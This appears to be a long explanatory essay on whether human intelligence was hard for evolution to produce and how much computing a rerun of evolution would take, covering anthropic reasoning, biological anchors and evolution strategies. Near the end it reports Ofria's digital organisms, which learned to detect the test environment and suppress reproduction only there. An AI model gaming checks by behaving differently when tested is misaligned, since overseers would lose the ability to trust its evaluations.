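Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms without knowing its number, then learn that it is between 1 and 10.

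| | Before you learn the room number | After you learn it is 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | heads and tails equally likely | heads 100 times as likely |
| With self-indication added | tails 100 times as likely | heads and tails equally likely |

The reasoning from the coin example also applies to two extreme theories about evolution. The first is that most planets with life produce human-level intelligence, and the second is that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. With self-sampling alone, our existence doesn't favour either theory, because under both, all observers live on planets where intelligence evolved. Adding self-indication multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because it implies that observers like us are more numerous by the same factor. No biological evidence could realistically outweigh that. Even if the evidence favoured the second theory by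 a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts self-indication should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the first.

This assumption would rescue the premise that intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, but many people will think it proves too much. It also makes us certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if we initially gave that idea any chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption would undermine their result, but add that it would equally undermine any other scientific finding that implies fewer observers.

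The assumption's support for easy evolution also has limits, because we see no aliens and we evolved late. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, so the assumption favours moderate difficulty over very low difficulty.

Someone who rejects self-indication can still estimate how much our luck could matter. Supporters of the evolutionary argument often use the total computation in evolutionary history as a guide to what intelligence requires. If evolution succeeded only because it ran on a vast number of planets, that total could be far too low. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, an online discussion, considers a case in which only one planet in 10²⁰ succeeds within about 10 billion years. If success depends on n hard steps, the chance rises as the nth power of the time, so multiplying the time by 10^(20/n)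 would make success likely on a single planet. Evolution would have to run 100 times as long with ten hard steps, 100,000 times as long with four, and 10²⁰ times as long with one.

So a given amount of luck is better news for engineers if it was spread over many hard steps than if a single step needed all of it. The figure of one in 10²⁰ is uncertain because it comes from Hanson's estimate of how far apart civilisations are. In an infinite universe, the real chance could be far smaller.

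### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under the self-sampling assumption, we can still learn from abilities that observers don't need in order to exist. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and we think the two possibilities are equally likely. Our existence did not depend on bats, so finding echolocation here makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. By the same reasoning, complex brains outside our line of descent are evidence about how easily complex brains evolve.

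Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was probably a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved the large brains that impressed Moravec, and they have good memories and use tools. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, crows and parrots perform about as well as chimpanzees on many tasks, though their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs roughly 400.

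The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived around 320 million years ago, and both groups could have inherited the same basic brain circuits from it. Studies published in 2025 make this less likely. They compared how circuits form in the embryonic pallium, the upper part of the front of the brain, which forms the neocortex in mammals. According to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals* (2025), biologists had assumed that the pallium contained similar types of neuron and equivalent circuits in both groups. The studies found that birds and mammals build these circuits from neurons that arise in different places and at different times. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that researchers concluded complex circuits probably arose independently in the two groups.

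*Conscious birds* describes layers and columns in the sensory areas of the bird pallium that resemble those of the mammalian cortex. If birds and mammals reached similar circuits by different routes, such circuits were probably not very hard to find.

However, the independence is only partial. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, a study of vision in birds, notes that most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, have stayed much the same in mammals, birds and reptiles, while the excitatory neurons have diverged. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* explains that biologists also still disagree about which divisions of the pallium correspond across these groups.

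Octopuses are the better test because their lineage split from ours much earlier, but even they share some of our inheritance, such as neurons. Neurons may have evolved only once, though some biologists think that comb jellies evolved theirs separately. Eyes show how such an inheritance can matter. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of these animals already had. The worm from which we and octopuses descend could have had something as useful for building brains as opsins are for building eyes, but much less likely to evolve.

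If Earth was lucky in the design of its early nervous systems, that luck could be hard to detect from the timing of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first design to appear permanently shuts out others, and few such designs can develop into a human-level brain. The planets where intelligence did evolve would show no unusual delay, so a count of hard steps based on timing would not detect this luck.

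We also can't be sure that the kind of intelligence crows and octopuses have could develop into ours. A chess program beats every human at chess without being a step towards general intelligence, and these animals' abilities might not be a step towards it either. Shulman concludes in a set of slides that there are three possibilities: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a simple nervous system, it may be a hard step from the level of a crow or chimpanzee, or the ancestral nervous system may itself have been unusually easy to extend.

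No other living species has reached our level of intelligence either, even though many had as much time. This may be because the first species to reach it fills the niche and keeps others out. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, and modern humans may have driven them to extinction. But this can't explain why no species reached our level 50 million years earlier, when the niche was still empty.

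Convergence therefore makes it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to the abilities of crows and octopuses. It provides much less evidence about whether the origin of neurons or the final steps to human thought required such luck.

### Hard steps since the chimpanzee

The timing model limits how much luck evolution could have needed since our split from chimpanzees 6.5 million years ago. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last one happened in the human line. The other six could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them happened after the split is about 6 × 6.5 / 4,500, or less than 1%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since the split.

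Language is the usual candidate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that human language depends on an operation that combines two items into a set, which can then become part of a larger set. If this operation required a particular combination of mutations that were useless separately, it could have been extremely unlikely to evolve. Other researchers think that language evolved gradually under selection, much as eyes did. Mills and colleagues support the gradual view by citing a review that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals.

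Some participants in the online discussion argue that the change from ape to human was too quick to include any hard step. Whether it was too quick depends on when the step first became possible. If any large-brained bird or mammal could have taken it, the step had been possible for tens or hundreds of millions of years, and its recent date is not surprising. If only an ape could have taken it, the wait was at most about 25 million years. With seven hard steps, the chance of a wait that short before the last one is about 3%, which is evidence against a hard step but does not rule it out.

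The hard step could also have come before the brain growth of the last few million years. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a model in which intelligence needs two parts. A very improbable part appears once by luck, and ordinary selection then improves an easier part that works with it. The brain growth could then have been easy, but only because the improbable part had already appeared.

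Carter's model also assumes that a lineage never loses a step it has taken. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends the model to include disasters that undo steps. A lineage that succeeds despite them has to complete the vulnerable steps in quick succession, so hard steps can bunch together shortly before observers appear. No asteroid impact has wiped out all animals with brains, but early human populations were small, so a new ability could easily have died out with the group that had it. If that happened often, more than one hard step could have fallen within the last few million years.

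## How much computing would it take to repeat evolution?

If evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence, programmers could in principle get the same result by simulating natural selection on a computer. The computer would have to be fast enough to repeat in a few years what took animals more than half a billion years. Several people have estimated how much computing that would take, and their estimates differ by about 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

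The usual method is to estimate how much computation brains performed over the course of evolution. In natural selection, a genotype's success depends on how the animal lives, so a program that copied this process would have to simulate the animal's brain as it grows, learns and acts. Shulman and Bostrom expect these simulations to take most of the computing. They start the count with the first nervous systems, because a machine that runs on electricity does not need the molecules that cells use to handle energy. They note that Eric Baum disagreed, arguing that some of the progress relevant to AI came earlier, in the way genomes are organised.

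### Two calculations

Shulman and Bostrom begin with insects, of which about 10¹⁹ are alive at any time. If each had 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, the total would be 10²⁴ neurons. This estimate is deliberately high, because most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Multiplying by ten to cover birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, since before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, who together had under 10¹⁸ neurons.

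The computing needed for each neuron depends on how closely the program imitates it. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a nerve cell's electrical behaviour, takes 1.2 million, and models that divide the cell into many compartments take up to 10,000 times more than that. Models that treat whole groups of neurons as units can be 1,000 times cheaper than the simple one, or about 1 FLOPS per neuron. To fit a billion years into a one-year run, the computer must also work a billion times faster than life did:

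lowest: 10²⁵ neurons × 1 FLOPS × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOPS

highest: 10²⁵ neurons × (1.2 × 10¹⁰) FLOPS × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ FLOPS

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The high end matches their inputs, but the low end is 1,000 times too small. It would be right only if a neuron needed just one operation every 17 minutes, far fewer than in any model they list.

Their own commentary fits the corrected figure better. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, it would take 100 years to reach 10³¹ FLOPS and 120 years to reach 10³⁴. They concluded that even a century of such growth would not be enough.

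The second calculation comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), in which Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the computing needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She used several biological quantities as starting points, or anchors. The smallest is the computation one human brain performs from birth to about age 32, roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest, the evolution anchor, is the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons.

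Cotra dates those neurons to about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. For the amount of computation going on at any moment, she uses nematodes, tiny worms that number about 10²¹. The best-studied species has some 7,500 synapses, so she allows 10,000 FLOPS per worm:

10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOPS = 10²⁵ FLOPS

10²⁵ FLOPS × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

She chose worms because their brains together do about as much computation as all the largest brains together. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOPS each come to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPS, slightly less than the worms' total. But there have been this many people only very recently, while the number of tiny animals has probably been about the same all along.

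Shulman and Bostrom's figure is a speed and Cotra's is a total, so comparing them requires a conversion, using about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds per year.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | FLOPS needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as printed | 3 × 10³⁸ | 10³¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end recalculated | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 10³⁴ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 4 × 10⁵¹ | 10⁴⁴ |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10³³ |

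With the correction, Cotra's figure is about a third of Shulman and Bostrom's low end. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because two differences between the estimates cancel. Cotra counts about a thirtieth as many neurons as Shulman and Bostrom do, since her worms have 302 neurons each, but she allows about 30 times as much computing per neuron. The remaining factor of three comes from her shorter period.

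Cotra also leaves out insects. A fruit fly's brain has roughly 50 million synapses, so if all 10¹⁹ insects had brains that size, they would add over 6 × 10²⁶ FLOPS by her method, more than 60 times the worms' share. Most insects are smaller than fruit flies, but her total could easily be ten times too low. She says she did not investigate these inputs very thoroughly, and she spreads her estimate over many orders of magnitude.

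### Why call it an upper bound?

A program that repeated everything selection did with nervous systems should get a similar result, and engineers who can improve on blind selection should need less computing. On this reasoning, the computing needed to repeat evolution is the most that human-level AI could require.

Cotra thinks there is about a 10% chance that even this much computing would not be enough with the methods of 2020, and that someone could defend 25%. Part of her evidence is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*. Training it took about 10²³ FLOP. By her figures, animal brains together performed that much computation in a hundredth of a second, so if engineers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons. The comparison slightly favors the engineers because AlphaStar could do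 only one thing, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

The bound fails, however, if evolution relied on something that the count leaves out.

### The cost of a world

The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected in 2022 that a rerun of evolution would have to compute what animals see, touch and eat, as well as the neurons that respond to it. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt quantify two of the comparisons he suggested. A computer that can run the video game *Minecraft* performs up to 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS, and one used to simulate the Earth's atmosphere performs about 4 × 10¹³. Running either for a billion years would add between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, at most a few trillionths of Cotra's total.

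But one copy of *Minecraft* could not hold 10²¹ worms. A fairer test is to give the simulated environment as much computing as the neurons, which would only double the total. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each square metre would get 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS, enough to run one copy of *Minecraft* for every patch five metres by five. Each patch would hold 50 million worms. If every worm needed a whole game's worth of physics, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, or 50 million times Cotra's figure. The correction could therefore be negligible or nearly eight orders of magnitude, depending on how much detail the animals need.

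Shulman and Bostrom think a simple simulated world would probably be enough. AI programs already worked in very abstract settings, such as proving theorems, and a well-designed test can reveal an ability with far less computing than a brain does in a lifetime. They also doubt that imitating nature as closely as possible is the best way to evolve intelligence, since a programmer could build a world that rewards abstract reasoning directly. This is plausible, but it changes the argument, because someone who designs a simpler world is no longer repeating a process known to have produced intelligence and has to assume that the simplification left out nothing important.

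At the other extreme, a blogger proposed simulating every atom. Ten billion people with 10²⁸ atoms each make 10³⁸ atoms, and multiplying by a million to cover other life and the surroundings gives 10⁴⁴. At one operation per atom per second, simulating them for 10¹⁶ seconds would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt object that one operation is almost certainly too few and that the factor of a million is arbitrary.

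### A limit from sunlight

Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, tried to avoid deciding which activities count. His calculation treats the whole Earth as a computer that runs on sunlight, and uses Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so the Earth could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a year. Erdil then makes four reductions:

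- Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures (2 to 3 orders of magnitude).
- Real systems use far more energy than Landauer's minimum (4 to 5 orders).
- Most of the sunlight does nothing for evolution (2 to 3 orders).
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, not 3 (2 orders).

Together these remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, leaving 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ FLOP a year. Erdil settles on 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

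The third reduction agrees with Lloyd and Reilly's estimate that photosynthesis captures well under 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth. The second reduction is about right for synapses but not for making proteins, which uses only about ten times Landauer's minimum. So 10⁴⁵ is a reasonable ceiling for the kind of computation brains do, but it is too low if the chemistry inside cells also counts. Ahuja and Schmidt add that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so even a computer running on all the sunlight reaching Earth might be unable to repeat evolution.

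They also replace Landauer's minimum with the efficiency of real bodies, and get 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP based on the brain's energy use and 2 × 10⁴⁰ based on the whole body's. They offer the lower figure as a tighter upper bound, but even the higher one seems too low to be an upper bound. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOPS on 20 watts, 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP would take about 10²⁷ joules. Spread over a billion years, that is about 40 billion watts, roughly a quarter of what the brains of people alive today use.

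### Neurons, cells and chemical bonds

Two physics papers from 2025 show how much the estimate depends on the unit counted. In *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, Philip Kurian first counts neurons. Earth's animals contain about 2 billion tonnes of carbon. If brains make up 1% of that and each neuron contains a billionth of a gram of carbon, there are 2 × 10²² neurons. At 1,000 operations a second each, they perform about 10²⁵ operations a second, the same rate as Cotra's worms.

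Kurian argues that this leaves out most of life's capacity. Complex cells contain protein fibres in which many molecules can share a single ultraviolet photon and release it faster than one molecule could alone. Kurian counts these very fast changes as possible operations. Lloyd and Reilly instead count each chemical bond that living things make or break. Photosynthesis captures 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts, and dividing that by the energy of a typical bond gives the number of bonds per second.

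| What counts as an operation | Operations per second today | Total over the history of life |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of animal neurons | 10²⁵ | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Making or breaking a chemical bond, in all life | 10³³–10³⁵ | 10⁵⁰–10⁵² |
| Light-driven changes in protein fibres, in all complex cells | 10⁴¹ | at most 10⁶⁰ |

The last row is the most speculative. Experiments support the claim that the fibres can change state this quickly, but not that cells use these changes to process information. The middle row is based on well-known chemistry, and it covers plants and bacteria, which do most of life's chemistry without any neurons. Lloyd and Reilly find that even in a human body, the brain accounts for at most a few percent of such operations.

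None of this means that Cotra's figure is too low by ten or twenty orders of magnitude, because forming a bond in a leaf is not a FLOP. If a rerun of evolution had to include the leaf's chemistry, a computer would need many FLOP for each bond, and the total would be far above 10⁵². If the rerun only had to include brains, it could leave out the leaf's chemistry. We can use physics to work out how many bonds formed, but we still have to judge which of them helped to produce intelligence.

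### Luck and the space to search

Cotra's total also assumes that a rerun would succeed. If our history was lucky, a rerun would probably have to last much longer. Erdil allows up to six orders of magnitude for this, which would raise the anchor to as much as 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Even if only one planet in 10²⁰ succeeds, this allowance is enough when the improbability is spread across at least four hard steps, but it is far too small if it all comes from a single step.

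In *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022), Jennifer Lin points out that repeating evolution would take a suitable set of designs to search, as well as enough computing. Evolution varied genomes, which cells could already turn into working nervous systems. A programmer would have to define a set of designs that includes one capable of general intelligence and that a computer can search efficiently, and nobody knows how to do that. Brains have many connections running backwards as well as forwards, and their wiring changes during life, so they may lie outside the designs that AI researchers usually consider. If the set leaves out every workable design, the search will fail whether it uses 10⁴¹ FLOP or 10⁶⁰.

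Lin's objection is the most damaging to the idea of a strict upper bound, but it is weaker against the forecast as a whole, because engineers may find a good design without searching as evolution did. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only a 10% weight in her forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, cut this to 3%, arguing that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms and that engineers can build in human knowledge. Yudkowsky wanted to discard the anchors, because he expected progress to come from new kinds of algorithm whose computing needs nobody could estimate from biology.

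### How much could a cleverer search save?

Cotra expected a programmer to search more efficiently than evolution in at least two ways. Population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, so they were probably far larger than the search required. Survival is also a very noisy test of intelligence, and a programmer could design a cleaner one. Her forecast assumed that better algorithms would cut the computation required by about five orders of magnitude by 2100, to 10³⁶ FLOP.

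She nevertheless left her 2020 estimate centred on 10⁴¹. The count might omit the forerunners of neurons, or the computing needed to simulate DNA in early animals that had hardly any neurons. She treated the likely savings as offsetting these gaps, which she called "an easy fudge".

Shulman and Bostrom also expected savings, but they found no basis for estimating them and wrote that they "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Taking five orders off their high end leaves 10³⁹ FLOPS, far out of reach. Taking 25 off the corrected low end leaves 10⁹, less than a phone can do. The range is so wide that the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution could be either trivially true or absurd.

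Population size shows why the savings are hard to estimate. A rerun that followed only our own line of descent, with 10,000 animals alive at a time instead of 10²¹, would take 10²⁴ FLOP if they all had worm-sized brains, a saving of 17 orders of magnitude. But our later ancestors had much bigger brains, and running 10,000 human-sized brains for two million years would alone take about 6 × 10³² FLOP, which reduces the saving to about eight orders of magnitude. Savings can also overlap, so we can't simply add up the orders of magnitude saved by each improvement. A cleaner test of fitness, for example, would help partly by making large populations unnecessary.

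No one knows whether such a small rerun would work. A programmer may need to include animals outside our lineage only as food, predators and rivals. Or those animals may have been the failed attempts that made one success likely, in which case a programmer would have to simulate many failures too. Which is true depends on how lucky our lineage was, and we can't determine that from the history of a single planet.

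## What can an engineer do that natural selection cannot?

To get evolution's result without repeating its history, a programmer has to search better than natural selection does. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) lists ways engineers do this. They can design a part now because another part will need it later, change several interdependent parts together, learn from a single test, trace the cause of a problem, and decide which changes are worth trying. They can also copy each other's work, since a programmer can post code online for everyone to use, whereas a better venom that evolves in snakes doesn't spread to foxes.

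### Foresight, coordination and choice of goal

Yudkowsky wrote that a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Natural selection takes far longer, partly because a mutation that depends on another is much less likely to spread while the other is rare. By Yudkowsky's figures, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to reach everyone in a population of 100,000, if chance does not eliminate it. Suppose a second mutation gives a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of the first. While 1% of the population carries the first, the second's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is about twice that, or 0.1%. Once everyone carries the first, that chance rises to 10%.

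An engineer's advantage over natural selection is greatest when partial changes are harmful. Suppose a bacterial gene would work better with five particular letters changed, but any smaller set of those changes kills the cell. All five changes then have to happen in one cell division. A particular change happens in roughly one division in 10¹⁰, so all five happen together in about one in 10⁵⁰. By the generous count used earlier, about 10⁴⁴ cells have ever lived, so the chance that even one of them had all five changes is about one in a million. A biologist can order the altered gene from a company that makes DNA, but has to know which five letters to change, and nobody knows this for most genes.

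Engineers can also choose a goal other than reproduction. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, warned that insisting on a particular trait rules out alternatives that might work just as well. Cheetahs evolved to be fast, but speed was not a goal set in advance, and stealth or a different metabolism might have served their ancestors equally well.

A fixed goal can also fail to guide a search if it doesn't reward partial progress. In Toffoli's example, a program has to evolve a camera. If it scores only finished cameras, no early design does better than any other. The engineer has to reward a lens, a shutter and a light-tight box in a sensible order, which means working out much of the design beforehand. Similarly, in the Avida experiments, the EQU operation never evolved unless the researchers also rewarded simpler operations.

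### The price of seeing only a score

Gradient methods give engineers a quantifiable advantage. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, notes that computing the slope in every direction takes at most four times as much work as computing the score. A method that uses only scores has to find the slope by trial. It takes a small step in a random direction, measures how the score changes, and moves forwards or backwards along that line.

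In a space with n dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the steepest one. On average, a move along it makes only about 1/n of the progress that the same method would make with the gradient. In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) proved that for convex (bowl-shaped) problems, methods that move in random directions usually need at most n times as many steps as methods that use the gradient.

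If gradient descent needs 1,000 steps to train a network with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and each step takes four evaluations, the total is 4,000 evaluations. The score-only method could need 10¹² steps with two evaluations each, or 2 × 10¹² evaluations. At a hundredth of a second per evaluation, gradient descent would take 40 seconds, and the score-only method could take about 630 years.

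This is an upper limit, and recent experiments show that the penalty can be far smaller. Some problems do come close to the limit. For noisy problems of a similar kind, theorists have proved that no method restricted to comparing pairs of scores can avoid a penalty proportional to n in the worst case. Natural selection also uses only scores, so engineers seem to have an enormous advantage in such cases.

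### Thirty copies and seven billion parameters

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, started with language models that other developers had already trained, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They tuned them with evolution strategies (ES), a family of methods that needs only scores. Each round has four stages:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a small random amount to every parameter in each copy.
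2. Score each copy on a set of problems.
3. Work out how far each score lies above or below the average of the 30.
4. Add up the 30 random changes, weighted by these relative scores, and move the original model a short way in the resulting direction.

Copies that scored below average get negative weights, so the model moves away from the changes that produced them. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) notes that researchers had long assumed ES needed populations in the thousands. According to Qiu and colleagues, earlier studies used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters.

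Qiu and colleagues compared ES with PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They tested the methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. All methods used the same number of training examples.

| Model | Correct before tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
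| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning doesn't have the true gradient here either. Answers are graded right or wrong, and that grade can't be differentiated, so PPO and GRPO estimate a gradient from sampled answers. Nesterov's factor of n applies only to comparisons with the exact gradient.

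The shape of the landscape explains more. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to solve small Sudoku puzzles and compared the copies with the original in every round. After an early phase, nearly every copy was worse than the original, yet the original kept improving.

This is possible because random changes to billions of parameters all have almost exactly the same length. The model sits near the top of a ridge, and a step of that length lowers every copy's score by a similar amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss and leaves the differences due to the slope. To check this, Dailey and colleagues tried 300 random changes at several sizes. Changes that did relatively well at a large size also tended to do relatively well at a small one. Following only the best of the 30 copies also worked,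 but less well than combining all of them.

In their model of the process, the expected gain from one round is roughly:

gain = a − b/N

The improvement depends on the number of copies, the gain from moving in the useful direction, and the loss from moving in all the other directions at once. The number of parameters matters only through the curvature of the landscape, so a billion directions in which the score hardly changes add almost nothing to the loss. If the loss is ten times the gain, ten copies achieve no improvement, 30 achieve 67% of the best possible improvement, and 1,000 achieve 99%. In the Sudoku experiment, the improvement levelled off at about 30 copies.

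With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues from the same geometry that ES can hardly find a useful direction among billions, and that repeated steps in irrelevant directions may carry a model far from its starting point. The geometry is correct, but the Sudoku model still improved, because most of its movement in irrelevant directions was nearly harmless.

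The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how many copies ES needs. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. Models three and six times as large did about as well with 16 copies as with 64.

All of these models had already been through pretraining, in which gradient descent trains a network to predict enormous amounts of text. Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that pretraining makes the remaining search easier. Useful changes to the weights were common for large pretrained models, rarer for small ones and extremely rare for untrained networks. They made 5,000 randomly changed copies of a pretrained model, kept the 50 that scored best and had them vote on each answer. With the same amount of training computation, this usually matched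 or beat PPO, GRPO and ES, though some of the improvement came from better formatting of answers.

Training from scratch is therefore a fairer test of search without a gradient. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model this way with ES. They needed large populations, and tested sizes up to 1,048,576. The model predicted text slightly better than one trained by gradient descent, but the two networks had different designs, so the difference can't be attributed to the training method alone. Both models were also very poor by modern standards.

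A living population could not copy this version of ES. If every mutant is less fit than its parent, selection keeps the parent's type. ES uses a record of all 30 changes, including the harmful ones, to build a model that none of those changes produced on its own. Recombination also pools changes from different individuals, but it can't reverse a harmful mutation and use the result.

### Learning from individual cases

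An average score can leave out information that an engineer would use. In 2009, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant built a theory around this limit. In his model, an organism must respond correctly to many combinations of conditions, such as which of 100 chemicals are present. Its performance is its average agreement with an ideal response, counting +1 for each match and −1 for each mismatch. Each generation, it produces a limited number of mutants, and selection keeps one that performs noticeably better or, if none does, one that performs about as well.

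Valiant calls a class of responses evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal response in the class with numbers of generations, mutants and trials that grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of conditions. He showed that rules such as "respond only if chemicals 3, 8 and 40 are all present" are evolvable if every combination of chemicals is equally common.

In 2008 Vitaly Feldman, working from an earlier version of the theory, proved that evolvability in Valiant's sense is equivalent to learning from correlational queries. Such a learner can propose a response and find out roughly how well it agrees with the ideal one on average, but it never sees the result for any particular case.

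Some rules are easy to learn from individual cases but not evolvable in Valiant's sense. The standard example is parity. Suppose a lamp is connected to 100 switches, but only some of them matter, and the lamp is on when an odd number of those are up. If someone guesses which switches matter and is wrong about just one, the guess predicts the lamp correctly in exactly half of all possible settings, the same as a guess that is wrong about 50. A search that uses only average scores therefore has nothing to guide it toward the right answer among about 10³⁰ possible guesses.

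Someone who can watch the lamp needs only 100 tests, putting up one switch at a time and seeing whether the lamp lights. Even if another person sets the switches at random, slightly more than 100 results are usually enough, because each result gives an equation and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

Like natural selection, gradient descent usually fails on large parity problems, because the slope it follows is also an average over many cases. The advantage on these problems comes from reasoning about individual results, as engineers do when they examine a broken part. It is unclear how much this matters in biology, because few organisms are likely to need to compute parity, and a class of responses counts as unevolvable if the search fails on even one of them.

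### Chaitin's toy model

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin compared evolution with design directly in a model he described in 2012. Each organism is a computer program that produces a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. The goal is the largest number that any program of up to n bits can produce. Chaitin found that the three ways of searching need very different numbers of steps:

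| Method | Steps | Steps if n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | about 2ⁿ | about 10³⁰¹ |
| Evolution by random mutation | between n² and n³ | a million to a billion |
| Design | about n | about 1,000 |

The proof relies on a number whose binary digits contain the information needed to reach the goal. The organism stores an estimate of this number, and mutation k tries to add a 1 in the kth place. A designer tries mutations 1 to n in order and keeps those that work. If mutations come at random, mutation k occurs a little less than once in k tries. Waiting for them all to occur in the right order therefore takes somewhat more than 1 + 2 + … + n tries, or about n²/2.

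In this model, evolution is vastly faster than exhaustive search, and design is a thousand to a million times faster than evolution when n is 1,000. But we can learn little about biology from the model, which has one organism at a time and no body, population or changing environment. A single mutation can rewrite the entire program, so the search isn't local. Some programs run forever, and Chaitin weeds them out with an imaginary device that can always determine whether a program will stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can do this for every program. The designer's advantage also depends on already knowing the right order in which to try things, which real engineers often have to discover.

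### Orgel's rule

Biologists know the chemist Leslie Orgel for the rule "Evolution is cleverer than you are," which warns against overconfidence. If a biologist can't see how something could have evolved, or why it is built as it is, the reason may be that billions of years of trials have included more variety than the biologist can imagine.

Experiments in digital evolution have given engineers similar surprises, and Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection of them in 2018. In one, Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied themselves too quickly. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there, so they passed the test and then multiplied quickly outside it.

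In 1996 Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell a low tone from a high one. It used fewer than 40 of the chip's logic cells and had no clock, which engineers would normally consider essential. Some of the cells had no logical connection to the output, yet the circuit stopped working properly when Thompson disabled them. It seems to have relied on physical effects that designers of digital circuits deliberately ignore. Because of this, it also did worse when he moved it to a different part of the same chip.

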